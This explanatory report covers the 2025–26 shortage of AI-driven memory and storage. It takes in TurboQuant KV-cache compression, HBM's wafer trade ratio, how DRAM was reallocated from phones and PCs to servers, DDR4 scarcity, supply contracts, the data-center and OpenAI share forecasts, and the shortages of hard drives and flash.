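On March 24, 2026, Google published a blog post about TurboQuant, a method that shrinks an existing model's cache without retraining the model. It stores each number in about 3 bits instead of 16 (Zandieh and Mirrokni, *TurboQuant*, 2026). Three bits allow only eight values. Simple rounding works badly if a few of the numbers in a key are much larger than the rest, because eight values spread widely enough to cover the large numbers are too far apart to distinguish the small ones. Many other methods therefore store a separate scale for each small block of numbers, which can add 1 or 2 bits per number.

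TurboQuant avoids this by treating each key or value as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and rotating it at random. The rotation preserves the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, which attention depends on, but spreads any unusually large number over all the coordinates. The coordinates then follow a known, roughly bell-shaped distribution whatever the original numbers were, so one set of rounding levels, calculated in advance, works for all of them. TurboQuant then applies another random transformation to the remaining error and uses the last of its bits to record the signs of the result, which removes a systematic bias from the comparison of queries with keys.

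*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), the original research paper, came out almost a year before the blog post. It proves that with b bits per number, the average squared error from rounding is at most about 2.7 × 4⁻ᵇ, as a fraction of the arrow's squared length, and that no method can guarantee less than 4⁻ᵇ for every possible input. Using one fewer bit per number therefore makes the error about four times as large, and even a perfect method of this general kind couldn't do much better.

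The paper tested TurboQuant on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 with both the full 16-bit cache and a 3.5-bit cache, and 49.44 with a 2.5-bit cache. With KIVI, an older method, it scored 50.16 at 5 bits, so the cache could already be made three times smaller with no apparent loss of quality.

The blog post reports that the cache became at least six times smaller with no loss on a test of finding one fact in a long text. For a cache of 16-bit numbers, that leaves fewer than 2.7 bits per number, close to the setting at which the paper found a slight loss on LongBench. The post also reports a speedup of up to eight times, but only for one step of the attention calculation and compared with 32-bit numbers.

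Memory shares fell within hours. Micron lost 3%, Western Digital 4.7% and SanDisk 5.7% as investors reconsidered how much memory AI would need, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Samsung fell by nearly 5% and SK Hynix by 6%, Quartz reports. Much of this is hard to explain by the technology, because the method had been public since April 2025, it doesn't shrink the weights, and Western Digital makes hard drives, which are far too slow to hold a running model's cache. Samsung's shares had tripled over the previous year, and Micron's and SK Hynix's had more than quadrupled, so some investors were probably just taking profits, as Digital Today suggests.

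The worry was reasonable, because TurboQuant at 3.5 bits would reduce the cache for the thousand users with long texts from 49.4 terabytes to 10.8. The effect on memory orders depends on how the operator uses the freed space. If customers are waiting, it can serve over four times as many of these texts with the same cache memory, and the lower cost of each answer encourages people to use AI more. The operator would buy less memory only if use grew more slowly than the savings. Digital Today reports that Ray Wang, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said removing such bottlenecks would lead to more powerful models, which would in turn need advanced hardware.

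TurboQuant was also less convenient than the blog post implied. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) found that it introduced small errors in every token and that its extra calculations slowed the system. Google had not released TurboQuant's code when *AnchorKV* (2026) compared the method with others in August. Outside programmers had written their own versions, but to match the published results they left the first two and last two layers uncompressed, which saves less memory.

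Demand for memory stayed strong. In April, SK Hynix said demand exceeded what it could supply (The Asia Business Daily, *SK hynix*). Song Chang-seok, its head of flash marketing, dismissed the idea that TurboQuant would weaken demand (The Investor, *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*). SK Hynix had an interest in saying so, but its later sales support these claims. Its revenue nearly doubled, from 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter (StorageNewsletter, *SK hynix*) to 104.6 trillion in the third (Quartr, *SK hynix Q3 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

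Higher prices account for part of that increase, and nobody knows how much memory customers would have ordered without compression. But SK Hynix probably could not have kept raising its prices if compression had freed enough memory to meet customers' needs. Investors remained nervous, and chip shares fell sharply again in early July, when one analyst cited doubts that spending on AI infrastructure could keep growing so fast. Micron's shares were still up nearly 230% since the start of the year, according to Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026).

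## How does making memory for AI reduce the supply of ordinary memory?

Memory makers can serve AI customers in two ways, and both leave less memory for phones and PCs. They can switch wafers to HBM, which reduces the total supply of bits because an HBM wafer yields only about a third as many as a DDR5 wafer. They can also sell data centers conventional DRAM that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs, which hardly changes the total supply.

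### Why HBM takes about three times the silicon

In December 2023, when HBM3E was about to enter production, Micron told investors that an HBM3E die (a single chip cut from the wafer) is roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die with the same capacity (*Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2023). Each stack also needs an extra logic die to connect it to the processor, and the complicated stacking lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

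The dies are larger because much of their area doesn't store data. Each die needs space for through-silicon vias, the tiny vertical connections that carry signals and power through the stack, and for extra circuits to move many bits at once. The common DDR5 chip that DRAMeXchange tracks has eight data connections, whereas an HBM3E stack has about a thousand and an HBM4 stack about two thousand, as ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports.

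Stacking increases the risk of failure. Suppose a stack has 12 memory dies, and each has a 98% chance of surviving assembly. Only 78% of the stacks will work, and a failed stack can waste 11 good dies. Makers therefore test the dies before stacking them and test the finished stack again, and every rejected die increases the number of wafers needed. If HBM dies are twice as large as DDR5 dies of the same capacity and the overall yield is two-thirds that of DDR5, HBM needs three times as many wafers to produce the same amount of memory.

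In May 2024, TrendForce estimated that HBM needed 60% more wafer area than conventional memory and had yields of 50–60%, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024). If nearly all conventional chips work, HBM takes 2.7 to 3.2 times as much wafer area as conventional memory once defective chips are counted.

The trade ratio, as analysts call it, is the number of bits of conventional DRAM given up to make one bit of HBM. Micron first put the figure at "more than two times" the wafer supply, then raised it to "approximately three times" in its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) referred to "the 3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5".

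On Micron's third-quarter earnings call (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that making one bit of HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Vera Rubin, meant giving up more than three bits of ordinary memory because the die was larger. He expected the ratio to move toward four with the next generation, HBM4E. Micron gave similar figures in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). Making 100 bits of HBM3E meant giving up about 300 bits of ordinary DDR memory, and the ratio would be nearly four to one by HBM4E.

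These figures hold only if both products use the same generation of manufacturing process, which isn't always true. Micron makes HBM4 on a process called 1-beta and is moving its other DRAM to the newer 1-gamma, which fits 30% more bits into the same area. When HBM4 made on 1-beta is compared with DDR5 made on 1-gamma, a ratio of three becomes 3.9. This might be one reason some estimates are higher, such as the ratio of four that TrendForce (2025) cited in December.

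### How much conventional DRAM did HBM displace?

A hypothetical factory makes 100 wafers of DDR5 a month, each holding one unit of bits. If it switches 10 wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of three, it will make 90 units of DDR5 and 3.3 units of HBM. Its supply of ordinary memory will fall by 10%, and its total supply of bits by about 6.7%.

In this example, the drop in DDR5 supply depends only on how many wafers the factory switches to HBM. AI companies order HBM by the gigabyte, so the ratio determines how many wafers their orders take. If the ratio rises to four, the same 3.3 units of HBM need 13.3 wafers, and the supply of DDR5 falls by 13.3%.

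TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates the real shares of wafers and bits. The figures date from June 2026, so those for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. The last two rows are calculated from TrendForce's figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
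| Implied trade ratio | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total bits lost to HBM, at a ratio of three | 12% | 15% | 20% |

The implied ratios are a useful check on Micron's claims, because the company has an interest in persuading investors that supply will stay tight. They are a little below three, as expected, because conventional DRAM includes older chips with fewer bits per wafer.

If the wafers used for HBM at the end of 2025 had gone to conventional DRAM instead, the supply of conventional DRAM would have been about 22% larger, which is more than a normal year's growth. The 22% is an upper limit, because makers added some of their capacity specifically for HBM and might not have built it otherwise.

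The additional loss during 2026 is much smaller. The share of wafers left for conventional DRAM falls from 82% to 78%, which reduces its supply by about 5% compared with an unchanged split. But the factories' total output was growing. IDC expected 16% more DRAM bits in 2026, and Micron expected about 20%. With HBM's share of bits rising by only one percentage point, the supply of conventional DRAM would still grow by roughly 15–19%. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls the split a "zero-sum game", in which every wafer for an Nvidia processor's HBM is one denied to a mid-range phone. This is true of any particular wafer, but with total output growing, the supply of both kinds of memory could increase.

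Much of the growth in conventional DRAM was going to servers, so HBM alone doesn't explain why phone and PC makers were short of memory in January.

### The shift from phones and PCs to servers

Server modules use much the same DDR5 chips as PC modules, with some extra chips for error correction, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses the same type of LPDDR5X as phones. A memory maker therefore loses little of its total output, measured in bits, when it sells these chips to a cloud provider instead of a laptop maker.

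The effect on other customers can still be large. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of DRAM in one year and 120 in the next, and servers' share rises from 50% to 55%. Everyone else gets 54 units instead of 50, an increase of 8% in a year when supply grew by 20%. If phone and PC makers had planned to put much more memory in each device, they would be short even though no factory had reduced its output.

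TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), published the day before CES opened, reports that memory makers were assigning new capacity and their most advanced processes to server DRAM and HBM. US cloud providers had been bringing orders forward since late 2025 and were getting a larger share of the growth in supply. Memory makers had almost no stock left, so they could ship more only by processing more wafers. They also cut supply to PC makers and to the firms that assemble memory modules, and some PC makers had to buy from those firms at higher prices.

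Cloud providers were willing to pay more to secure supply, and other buyers had to match their prices to keep their allocation, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

Micron's results for September to November 2025 are consistent with this account. The company shipped only slightly more bits of DRAM than in the previous quarter. The unit that sells to phone and PC makers shipped fewer bits, but higher prices raised its revenue 13%. Revenue in the core data center unit, one of two that serve data centers, rose 51%, helped by what Micron called robust bit shipments. Each unit's results include flash as well as DRAM, so they don't show exactly how much DRAM shifted from phones and PCs to data centers.

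Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) forecast that data centers would account for more than half of the industry's DRAM and flash bits in 2026, for the first time. TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026) reports that in July Joseph Wu, an executive at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, expected HBM to make up nearly 10% of DRAM demand in bits and conventional server DRAM more than 40%. Even if each bit of HBM counts as three to allow for the extra wafers it needs, conventional server DRAM still has a larger share than HBM.

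Some of that DRAM goes into servers for websites, databases and other ordinary work, and some is used by the ordinary processors that AI agents rely on. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) reports that AI servers traditionally had one ordinary processor for every eight AI processors, but that new designs were moving toward one for every four, or one for every two in Vera Rubin.

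Makers can't redirect every chip at will, because different modules need different parts and have to be packaged and tested. According to TrendForce's outlook, reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, makers were producing more of the small server modules that customers wanted in the autumn of 2026, but limits on parts, testing capacity and wafer-line flexibility kept them from filling all the orders.

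### Which shift mattered more in early 2026?

The shift to server DRAM probably mattered more, partly because of its timing. In May 2024, TrendForce forecast that HBM would take 35% of advanced DRAM wafers by the end of that year, and that advanced wafers would be about 40% of all DRAM wafers, which implied that HBM would use about 14% of the total. If that forecast was roughly right, HBM's share rose by about four percentage points in 2025, and TrendForce expected a similar rise in 2026. Such a steady increase doesn't explain why the market tightened so abruptly in the autumn of 2025, whereas server demand did change abruptly. In December, Micron raised its estimate of growth in server shipments in 2025 to the high teens, from about 10% three months earlier.

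At a trade ratio of three, a wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM has to sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. HBM3E had previously cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. But makers set HBM prices once a year, while DDR5 prices were rising every quarter. TrendForce estimates that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM and was more profitable.

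Makers therefore had a short-term reason to move wafers out of HBM, and I-Connect007 reports that some were already shifting capacity toward DDR5. They couldn't shift much, because they had promised much of their HBM to customers in advance, and Micron had sold its entire supply for 2026. But HBM's price was falling relative to DDR5's at the time, which suggests that HBM was not the main new source of pressure.

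HBM had nevertheless made the market much more vulnerable. The cloud providers' rush for server DRAM would have done less damage if the wafers used for HBM had still been available for conventional DRAM. HBM may also have a larger effect in 2027, when TrendForce expects conventional DRAM's share of wafers to fall from 78% to 70%.

### Why did DDR4 become scarce too?

AI servers hardly use DDR4, but its price was rising by as much as 50% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *DDR4 Reportedly Leads Legacy Memory Rally with Q1 Prices Up to 50%* (2026). In *2026 AI Server Market Trends*, TrendForce had forecast that consumer DRAM prices would rise despite weak demand, because so little DDR3 and DDR4 was available.

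The large makers had been moving away from older chips for years. After the glut of 2022–23, Micron moved idle equipment from its older production lines to newer processes, which fit more bits on a wafer but need more steps, so the same equipment can process fewer wafers. Micron expected its wafer capacity at the end of its 2024 financial year to be more than 10% below its 2022 peak, and believed the rest of the industry was doing the same.

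In June 2025, Micron announced that it would stop supplying DDR4 and LPDDR4, the phone equivalent, to high-volume customers. The last shipments were due roughly between December and March, just as DDR5 was running short. Micron kept supplying makers of cars, industrial machines and networking equipment, and was investing in its Virginia factory to continue doing so.

Reports conflict on whether Samsung extended DDR4 production. Reuters' sources said it had decided to, and TrendForce's *1Q26 Server DRAM Datasheet* also describes suppliers extending their support for DDR4. But the newspaper reported in January 2026 that Samsung was keeping to its schedule for ending production. Both could be true if Samsung had postponed the end date and then refused to move it again. Either way, buyers couldn't count on a long-term supply.

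Many of those buyers, such as makers of routers and factory controllers, could not quickly redesign their products for DDR5, so they had to pay more for DDR4 or stop production. As corporate customers bought more DDR4, chipmakers moved capacity to it from the even older DDR3, and some types of DDR3 became very hard to find.

The Taiwanese makers benefited from the higher prices but were far too small to replace the lost supply. The three leaders held about 90% of the market, so all the other makers together would have had to expand by almost a third to replace products worth just 3% of it. Chinese companies among them were increasing their output of DDR5. Nanya was building a new factory, but in July 2026 it did not expect to start increasing production there until early 2027.

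蘇 reports that the large makers were still cutting consumer DRAM output in October 2026 and that buyers depended heavily on the Taiwanese companies. By then AI was probably adding to demand for these chips indirectly, through SSDs. SSDs contain some DRAM as well as flash, and most of the recent growth in orders for consumer DRAM came from SSD makers.

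## Which buyers got the memory, and on what terms?

Cloud providers were getting a growing share of the world's memory in January 2026, but even the largest did not yet know how much they would receive that year. According to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), the big cloud providers and server makers in North America and China were still negotiating their annual DRAM agreements. Memory makers could not fill every request, so they based each customer's allocation on their estimate of what it really needed, and tried to keep all their most important accounts supplied.

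Memory makers could not take orders at face value, because buyers have an incentive to exaggerate their needs during a shortage. A server maker that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of whatever it orders has a reason to ask for 200. If the memory maker believes the order, a more honest customer gets less than it needs.

### Terms for large and small buyers

Buyers of HBM had the firmest terms. By mid-December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Terms for conventional DRAM were much less certain. In October, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for open-ended orders, offering to take as much as it could deliver at any price, two people briefed on the talks told Reuters. Such orders don't guarantee the buyer any particular quantity, but they give Micron a customer for every spare chip.

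The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix in October and November to lobby for supplies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026*, Counterpoint analyst MS Hwang said that buyers now had to get on a plane to secure an allocation and that makers were already selling their 2028 capacity.

TrendForce reports that American phone brands had settled most of their memory contracts by early February, after starting talks in late 2025. Chinese brands were still finishing their contracts for the previous quarter, and TrendForce expected little progress on the new ones until the end of February. They therefore had to plan their spring phones without a firm memory price, in a quarter when TrendForce expected phone DRAM prices to rise by about 90%. Even the largest PC makers, which had secured allocations,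 were using up their stocks.

Some customers wanted to commit for much longer. Winbond, which has about 1% of the DRAM market, told Reuters that one customer had asked for a six-year agreement. Micron was negotiating multi-year contracts with several key customers. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts on December 17 that these had "specific commitments" and a much stronger structure than earlier long-term agreements. A UBS analyst had heard that memory makers were bundling DDR5 with HBM, and in some cases with flash. Mehrotra confirmed only that the contracts would cover DRAM and flash, and that some were with customers outside data centers, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025).

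Some suppliers also wanted payment in advance. In February 2026, the chief executive of Phison said that at least one flash maker was demanding three years' payment in cash up front. A company that spends $10 million a year on flash would need $30 million before it received the first chip. Microsoft could easily meet such terms, but a small maker of cameras or routers might not be able to borrow the money. Prepayment also moves the risk of a later price drop from the memory maker to the customer.

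Small buyers without contracts had to accept whatever price a distributor offered that day. Eva Wu, a sales manager at the Shenzhen component trader Polaris Mobility, told Reuters that quotes that used to be good for a month now expired within a day, and sometimes within an hour. Distributors had little choice, because they had to replace the chips they sold. If the price rises 2% a day, a distributor that honors a month-old quote sells its chips for about 45% less than they cost to replace. In November, Samsung stopped quoting DDR5 prices altogether because it couldn't promise to supply more than its existing contracts required, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026).

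### Micron's unfilled orders and the end of Crucial

On the same December call, Mehrotra said Micron could meet "about 50% to two-thirds" of demand from several key customers in the medium term, and that the gap between supply and demand was the widest the company had ever seen. The range hadn't changed three months later, according to Value the Markets' *Micron (NASDAQ*, which cites a March 19, 2026, interview with Mehrotra.

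To fill those customers' orders in full, Micron would have had to ship them 1.5 to 2 times as much memory, but it planned to increase its total shipments by only about 20% in 2026. The first figure is based on what customers asked for, which may be more than they needed, so it probably overstates how much work they had to cancel or postpone. It also covers only "several key customers", whom Mehrotra did not name.

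On December 3, 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old brand of memory modules and SSDs for consumers. It would keep shipping to shops until the end of February 2026 and would still honor warranties. Micron (2025) said that data centers had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

After criticism from PC builders, Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing executive, argued that the company was still serving consumers through other channels, such as by selling memory to laptop makers. Williams accepts in *Micron says DRAM supply drought could last until 2028 after Crucial backlash* that this may be technically true but points out that it doesn't help someone who wants to upgrade a PC. Other companies still sold modules to people upgrading their PCs, but those companies have to buy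 their chips from memory makers, and TrendForce had found in January that the makers were cutting supplies to them too. Micron did not disclose how much memory the closure would free, so the effect on data center supply is unknown.

### Why a cloud provider can outbid a phone maker

A phone maker earns money from a gigabyte of memory once, when it sells the phone, while a cloud provider can rent out a gigabyte for years as part of a server. As a rough example, suppose a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM sells for $800, and its maker keeps 10% of that as profit. Suppose a cloud provider rents out each AI processor in a Vera Rubin cabinet for $5 an hour, 80% of the time for five years, and keeps 30% of the revenue as profit. Each processor's share of the cabinet's DRAM, including HBM, is about 1,040 gigabytes.

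| | Phone | AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 12 GB | 1,040 GB |
| Revenue | $800 | $175,200 |
| Revenue per gigabyte | $67 | $169 |
| Profit per gigabyte | $7 | $51 |

A memory price increase of $7 a gigabyte would wipe out the phone maker's profit unless it can charge more for the phone. The cloud provider could absorb an increase seven times as large. Makers of cheap phones have even less room, since a $200 phone with 6 gigabytes and a 3% profit margin earns only $1 of profit per gigabyte.

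The prices and margins in this example are assumptions, and the cloud provider's result depends heavily on them. The provider has to buy the memory years before it earns most of the revenue. If rents fell to $3.50 an hour and its costs stayed the same, it would make no profit. But as long as it expects strong demand, it has another reason to pay almost any price for memory: without enough, it can't use the far more expensive processors.

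Micron's accounts show that phone and PC makers kept bidding for memory. Between September and November 2025, the gross margin of the unit that serves them (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose by 17 percentage points to 54%. Micron's cloud unit had a margin of 66%, but its other data center unit had only 51%. So phone and PC makers were already paying enough to be attractive customers. Their difficulty was having to keep matching the cloud providers' offers as prices kept rising.

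Memory makers don't always sell to whoever brings in the most money that quarter. According to a Korean report summarized by TrendForce, Samsung first planned to favor server DRAM over HBM4 because server DRAM prices had been roughly doubling every quarter. It changed its mind as demand for HBM4 grew among major customers, including Nvidia and AMD. A company that turned Nvidia away in 2026 might have trouble winning it back for the next generation of processors, when server DRAM might be cheap again.

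### Nvidia, Google and Microsoft

Nvidia appears to have had the most secure position of the three. Reuters reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the price rise significant but said the company had secured a substantial supply. Nvidia builds HBM into its processors, so cloud providers that buy them get the HBM too. They still need DRAM for their other servers, and have to compete for it themselves or through a server maker.

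Google also designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, so it competes with Nvidia for HBM. On Micron's December call, a J.P. Morgan analyst said that planned 2026 shipments of custom processors, including Google's and Amazon's, had risen significantly over the previous three or four months (MarketBeat). The analyst expected these processors to use HBM3E, but Micron had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2026. When asked how Micron would manage the extra demand, Mehrotra said only that it would adjust its mix of HBM3E and HBM4 to what customers required.

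Microsoft was one of the four companies that offered Micron open-ended orders, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, it said in late October 2026 that demand for its AI infrastructure still exceeded what it had available. The memory shortage was probably not the only reason, because Microsoft was also waiting for delayed capacity from outside suppliers. None of the three companies has said how much memory it received, so their shares of the supply are unknown.

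### Would data centers take 70% of the memory?

Early in 2026, many people repeated a forecast that data centers would take 70% of all the memory made that year. Tom's Hardware put it in a headline and credited an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. TechRadar's *It really is the craziest time ever* describes the same article, but says that data centers, including those not used for AI, would take over 70% of the *high-end* memory chips. The forecast probably came from TrendForce, whose analyst Avril Wu is quoted in both accounts, although neither clearly attributes it.

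Micron and Nanya forecast that data centers will take about half of all memory bits in 2026. Data centers' share of wafers would be higher because of HBM, but still only about 58% on Nanya's figures, so 70% is too high for memory as a whole.

The narrower version could well be right. If data centers use half of all DRAM and everything they buy counts as high-end, they would use 70% of high-end DRAM as long as about 71% of all DRAM is high-end. The rest would be older types, such as the DDR4 in routers and the DDR3 in televisions. Without a definition of "high-end", the forecast can't be tested more precisely, and it isn't clear whether it includes flash.

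### Did OpenAI take 40% of the world's DRAM?

The other popular figure began with the letters of intent that OpenAI signed with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025 for its Stargate data centers. The companies described the agreement in slightly different ways:

- OpenAI (2025) said that the two makers planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month".
- SK Group (2025), SK Hynix's parent, said that OpenAI's demand for HBM could reach 900,000 wafers a month, more than twice what the whole industry could then make. It left the actual volumes to further discussions.
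- Samsung (2025) said that OpenAI's memory demand might reach 900,000 wafers a month and that Samsung would "contribute toward meeting this need".

None of them announced a purchase or mentioned 40%, a figure that came from press coverage. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) cites an estimate from Tom's Hardware that the demand "may represent as much as 40%" of world output. People later repeated the story as if OpenAI had bought the memory or was already using it.

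The 40% figure is reasonable. If OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month are 40% of the total, the world makes 2.25 million. NewKerala's total of about 1.5 million would raise OpenAI's share to 60%, but that total seems too low. Burch puts the capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix alone at about 1.3 million in February 2026, which would leave only 200,000 wafers for Micron, CXMT and all the smaller makers.

The timing is a bigger problem. Reuters reports that Stargate would need up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029, and a South Korean presidential adviser gave the same year. Supplying that much in 2026 would have taken more than two-thirds of Samsung and SK Hynix's combined output.

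Burch treats 900,000 wafers a month as contracted, though OpenAI had not bought them, and so tries to explain a surplus that did not exist. At that rate OpenAI would receive 10.8 million wafers a year, while Burch estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate needs about 3 million in total. (Burch's own inputs, 3 million circuit boards that each use half a wafer of memory, give 1.5 million.) One explanation Burch considers is that OpenAI was cornering the supply to stop people from running AI models on their own devices.

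Kotaku also wrote in March 2026 that the letters were not legally binding and only preceded a possible purchase. It cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and its partner Oracle had canceled an expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas, partly because OpenAI's forecasts of its needs kept changing.

The only sizable direct purchase reported by late 2026 was far smaller. Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 in the second half of 2026 for the first AI processor that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. The figure comes from unnamed sources in a Korean newspaper, cited in Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026). It equals 100 million gigabytes, about as much HBM as 4,800 Vera Rubin cabinets contain. In September, TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) still described Samsung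 as the reported supplier of HBM4 for the processor, by then called Jalapeño.

OpenAI's order would be about 7% of Samsung's HBM output for the year, according to The Mainstream's *Samsung to supply HBM4 memory for OpenAI’s next-gen AI chip* (2026). HBM was forecast to make up 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026. So even if Samsung made all the world's HBM, the order would be less than 0.7% of all DRAM bits. Counting each bit three times, to allow for the extra silicon HBM needs, still gives less than 2%.

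OpenAI uses much more memory than it buys directly, because it also runs its models on other companies' processors. In October 2025 it agreed to a multi-year deal for AMD's AI processors, and a Korean newspaper reported that Samsung would supply the HBM4 for them, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Supply HBM4 for AMD MI450 in OpenAI Deal* (2025). There is no public figure for OpenAI's total, but 40% of the world's DRAM is very hard to believe for 2026. All data centers together were expected to use only a little over half, which would leave little more than a tenth for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and all other data center operators.

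The letters may still have helped set off the rush for DRAM that AMD's David McAfee described at CES, but they did not guarantee OpenAI a supply. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul on October 31, 2026, and then had lunch with SK Group's chairman. By then Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. SK Hynix considered its production through 2029 effectively taken, although customers were still negotiating over some of it. They were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could supply. TechRadar reports that Altman's visit ended with no new memory deal announced.

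## Why did flash storage and hard drives run short too?

In the autumn of 2025, cloud providers couldn't get enough nearline hard drives to store their data, so they ordered high-capacity SSDs instead. Flash makers had been cutting production when these orders arrived, and they gave data centers priority over phones and PCs. Some also converted flash lines to DRAM, which was more profitable. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports that Wallace Kou, head of Silicon Motion, which designs SSD controller chips, said in November that severe shortages of hard drives, DRAM, HBM and flash all at once had "never happened before".

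### The wait for hard drives

A buyer of nearline hard drives normally waits a few weeks for delivery. By September 2025 the wait was more than 52 weeks, according to TrendForce figures in StorageNewsletter's *Soaring Inference AI Demand Triggers Severe Nearline HDD Shortages, Says TrendForce*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI triggers hard drive shortage amidst DRAM squeeze* gave a figure of two years, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. These waits probably applied mainly to drives that customers wanted on top of their existing orders, because the two largest makers had already promised most of their output:

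- October 28, 2025: Seagate described its nearline production as "largely committed" through 2026 in Seagate's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).
- October 30: Western Digital had purchase orders from its seven largest customers for the first half of 2026, and five of them had ordered for the whole year, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet.
- January 27, 2026: Seagate's nearline capacity was "fully allocated through calendar year 2026", its chief executive said in Seagate's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Purchase orders fixed both volumes and prices for every quarter.
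- By February 5: Western Digital's production for the year was fully booked too, as TrendForce News' *WD’s 2026 Production Fully Booked* (2026) reports.

AI companies use hard drives to store bulk data that they don't need to access quickly. TechRadar's *We're pretty much sold out for calendar 2026* lists backups, logs of what models have produced, and text and images collected from the web. Seagate adds checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. But some of the demand had little to do with AI. Seagate's most concrete example was YouTube, where people upload 20 million videos a day, up from 2 million three years earlier.

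Seagate met the extra demand with larger drives. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 190 exabytes (190 million terabytes) of storage, 26% more than a year earlier, while the number of drives it could make stayed roughly flat. It was moving to heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a tiny laser heats each spot as the head writes to it, so that the spots can be smaller. Drives with 3 terabytes per disc were already in use, and Seagate was preparing a version with 4. Seagate still can't fill rush orders, because the recording heads are cut from wafers that it has to start six to nine months before it delivers the drives.

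The hard drive shortage showed up more in waiting times than in prices. TrendForce's *AI Storage Demand Accelerates HDD Replacement* (2025) reported in October that the average price had risen by about a quarter, from 1.2–1.3 cents a gigabyte to 1.5–1.6 cents. But Seagate's price per terabyte for data centers fell by about 2% in the year to the last quarter of 2025, as its data center revenue rose 28% and the terabytes it shipped to them rose 31%. Much of the difference is probably due to long-term agreements, under which big customers were still paying prices they had negotiated earlier. Larger drives also tend to cost less per terabyte.

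### From hard drives to SSDs

Customers who couldn't wait for hard drives could turn to flash makers, which were building SSDs of 122 and 245 terabytes. By comparison, Seagate's cloud customers were buying hard drives that averaged nearly 26 terabytes. Many of these SSDs use quad-level cells (QLC), which store four bits each instead of the three in the more common triple-level cells (TLC), so the same number of cells holds a third more data. QLC flash wears out sooner, but this matters less for files that a company rarely changes.

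Consumer demand was weak in the second half of 2025, and buyers and sellers had expected flash prices to stabilize. Then cloud providers quickly redirected their orders from hard drives to QLC SSDs, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* (2025). SanDisk raised its prices by 10%, and Micron temporarily stopped giving quotes.

Hard drives hold most of the world's cloud data, so replacing even a small share of them with SSDs takes a lot of flash. Seagate alone shipped 165 million terabytes of hard drive capacity to data centers in the last quarter of 2025. Replacing 5% of that with SSDs would use as much flash as 16 million laptops with 512 gigabytes each.

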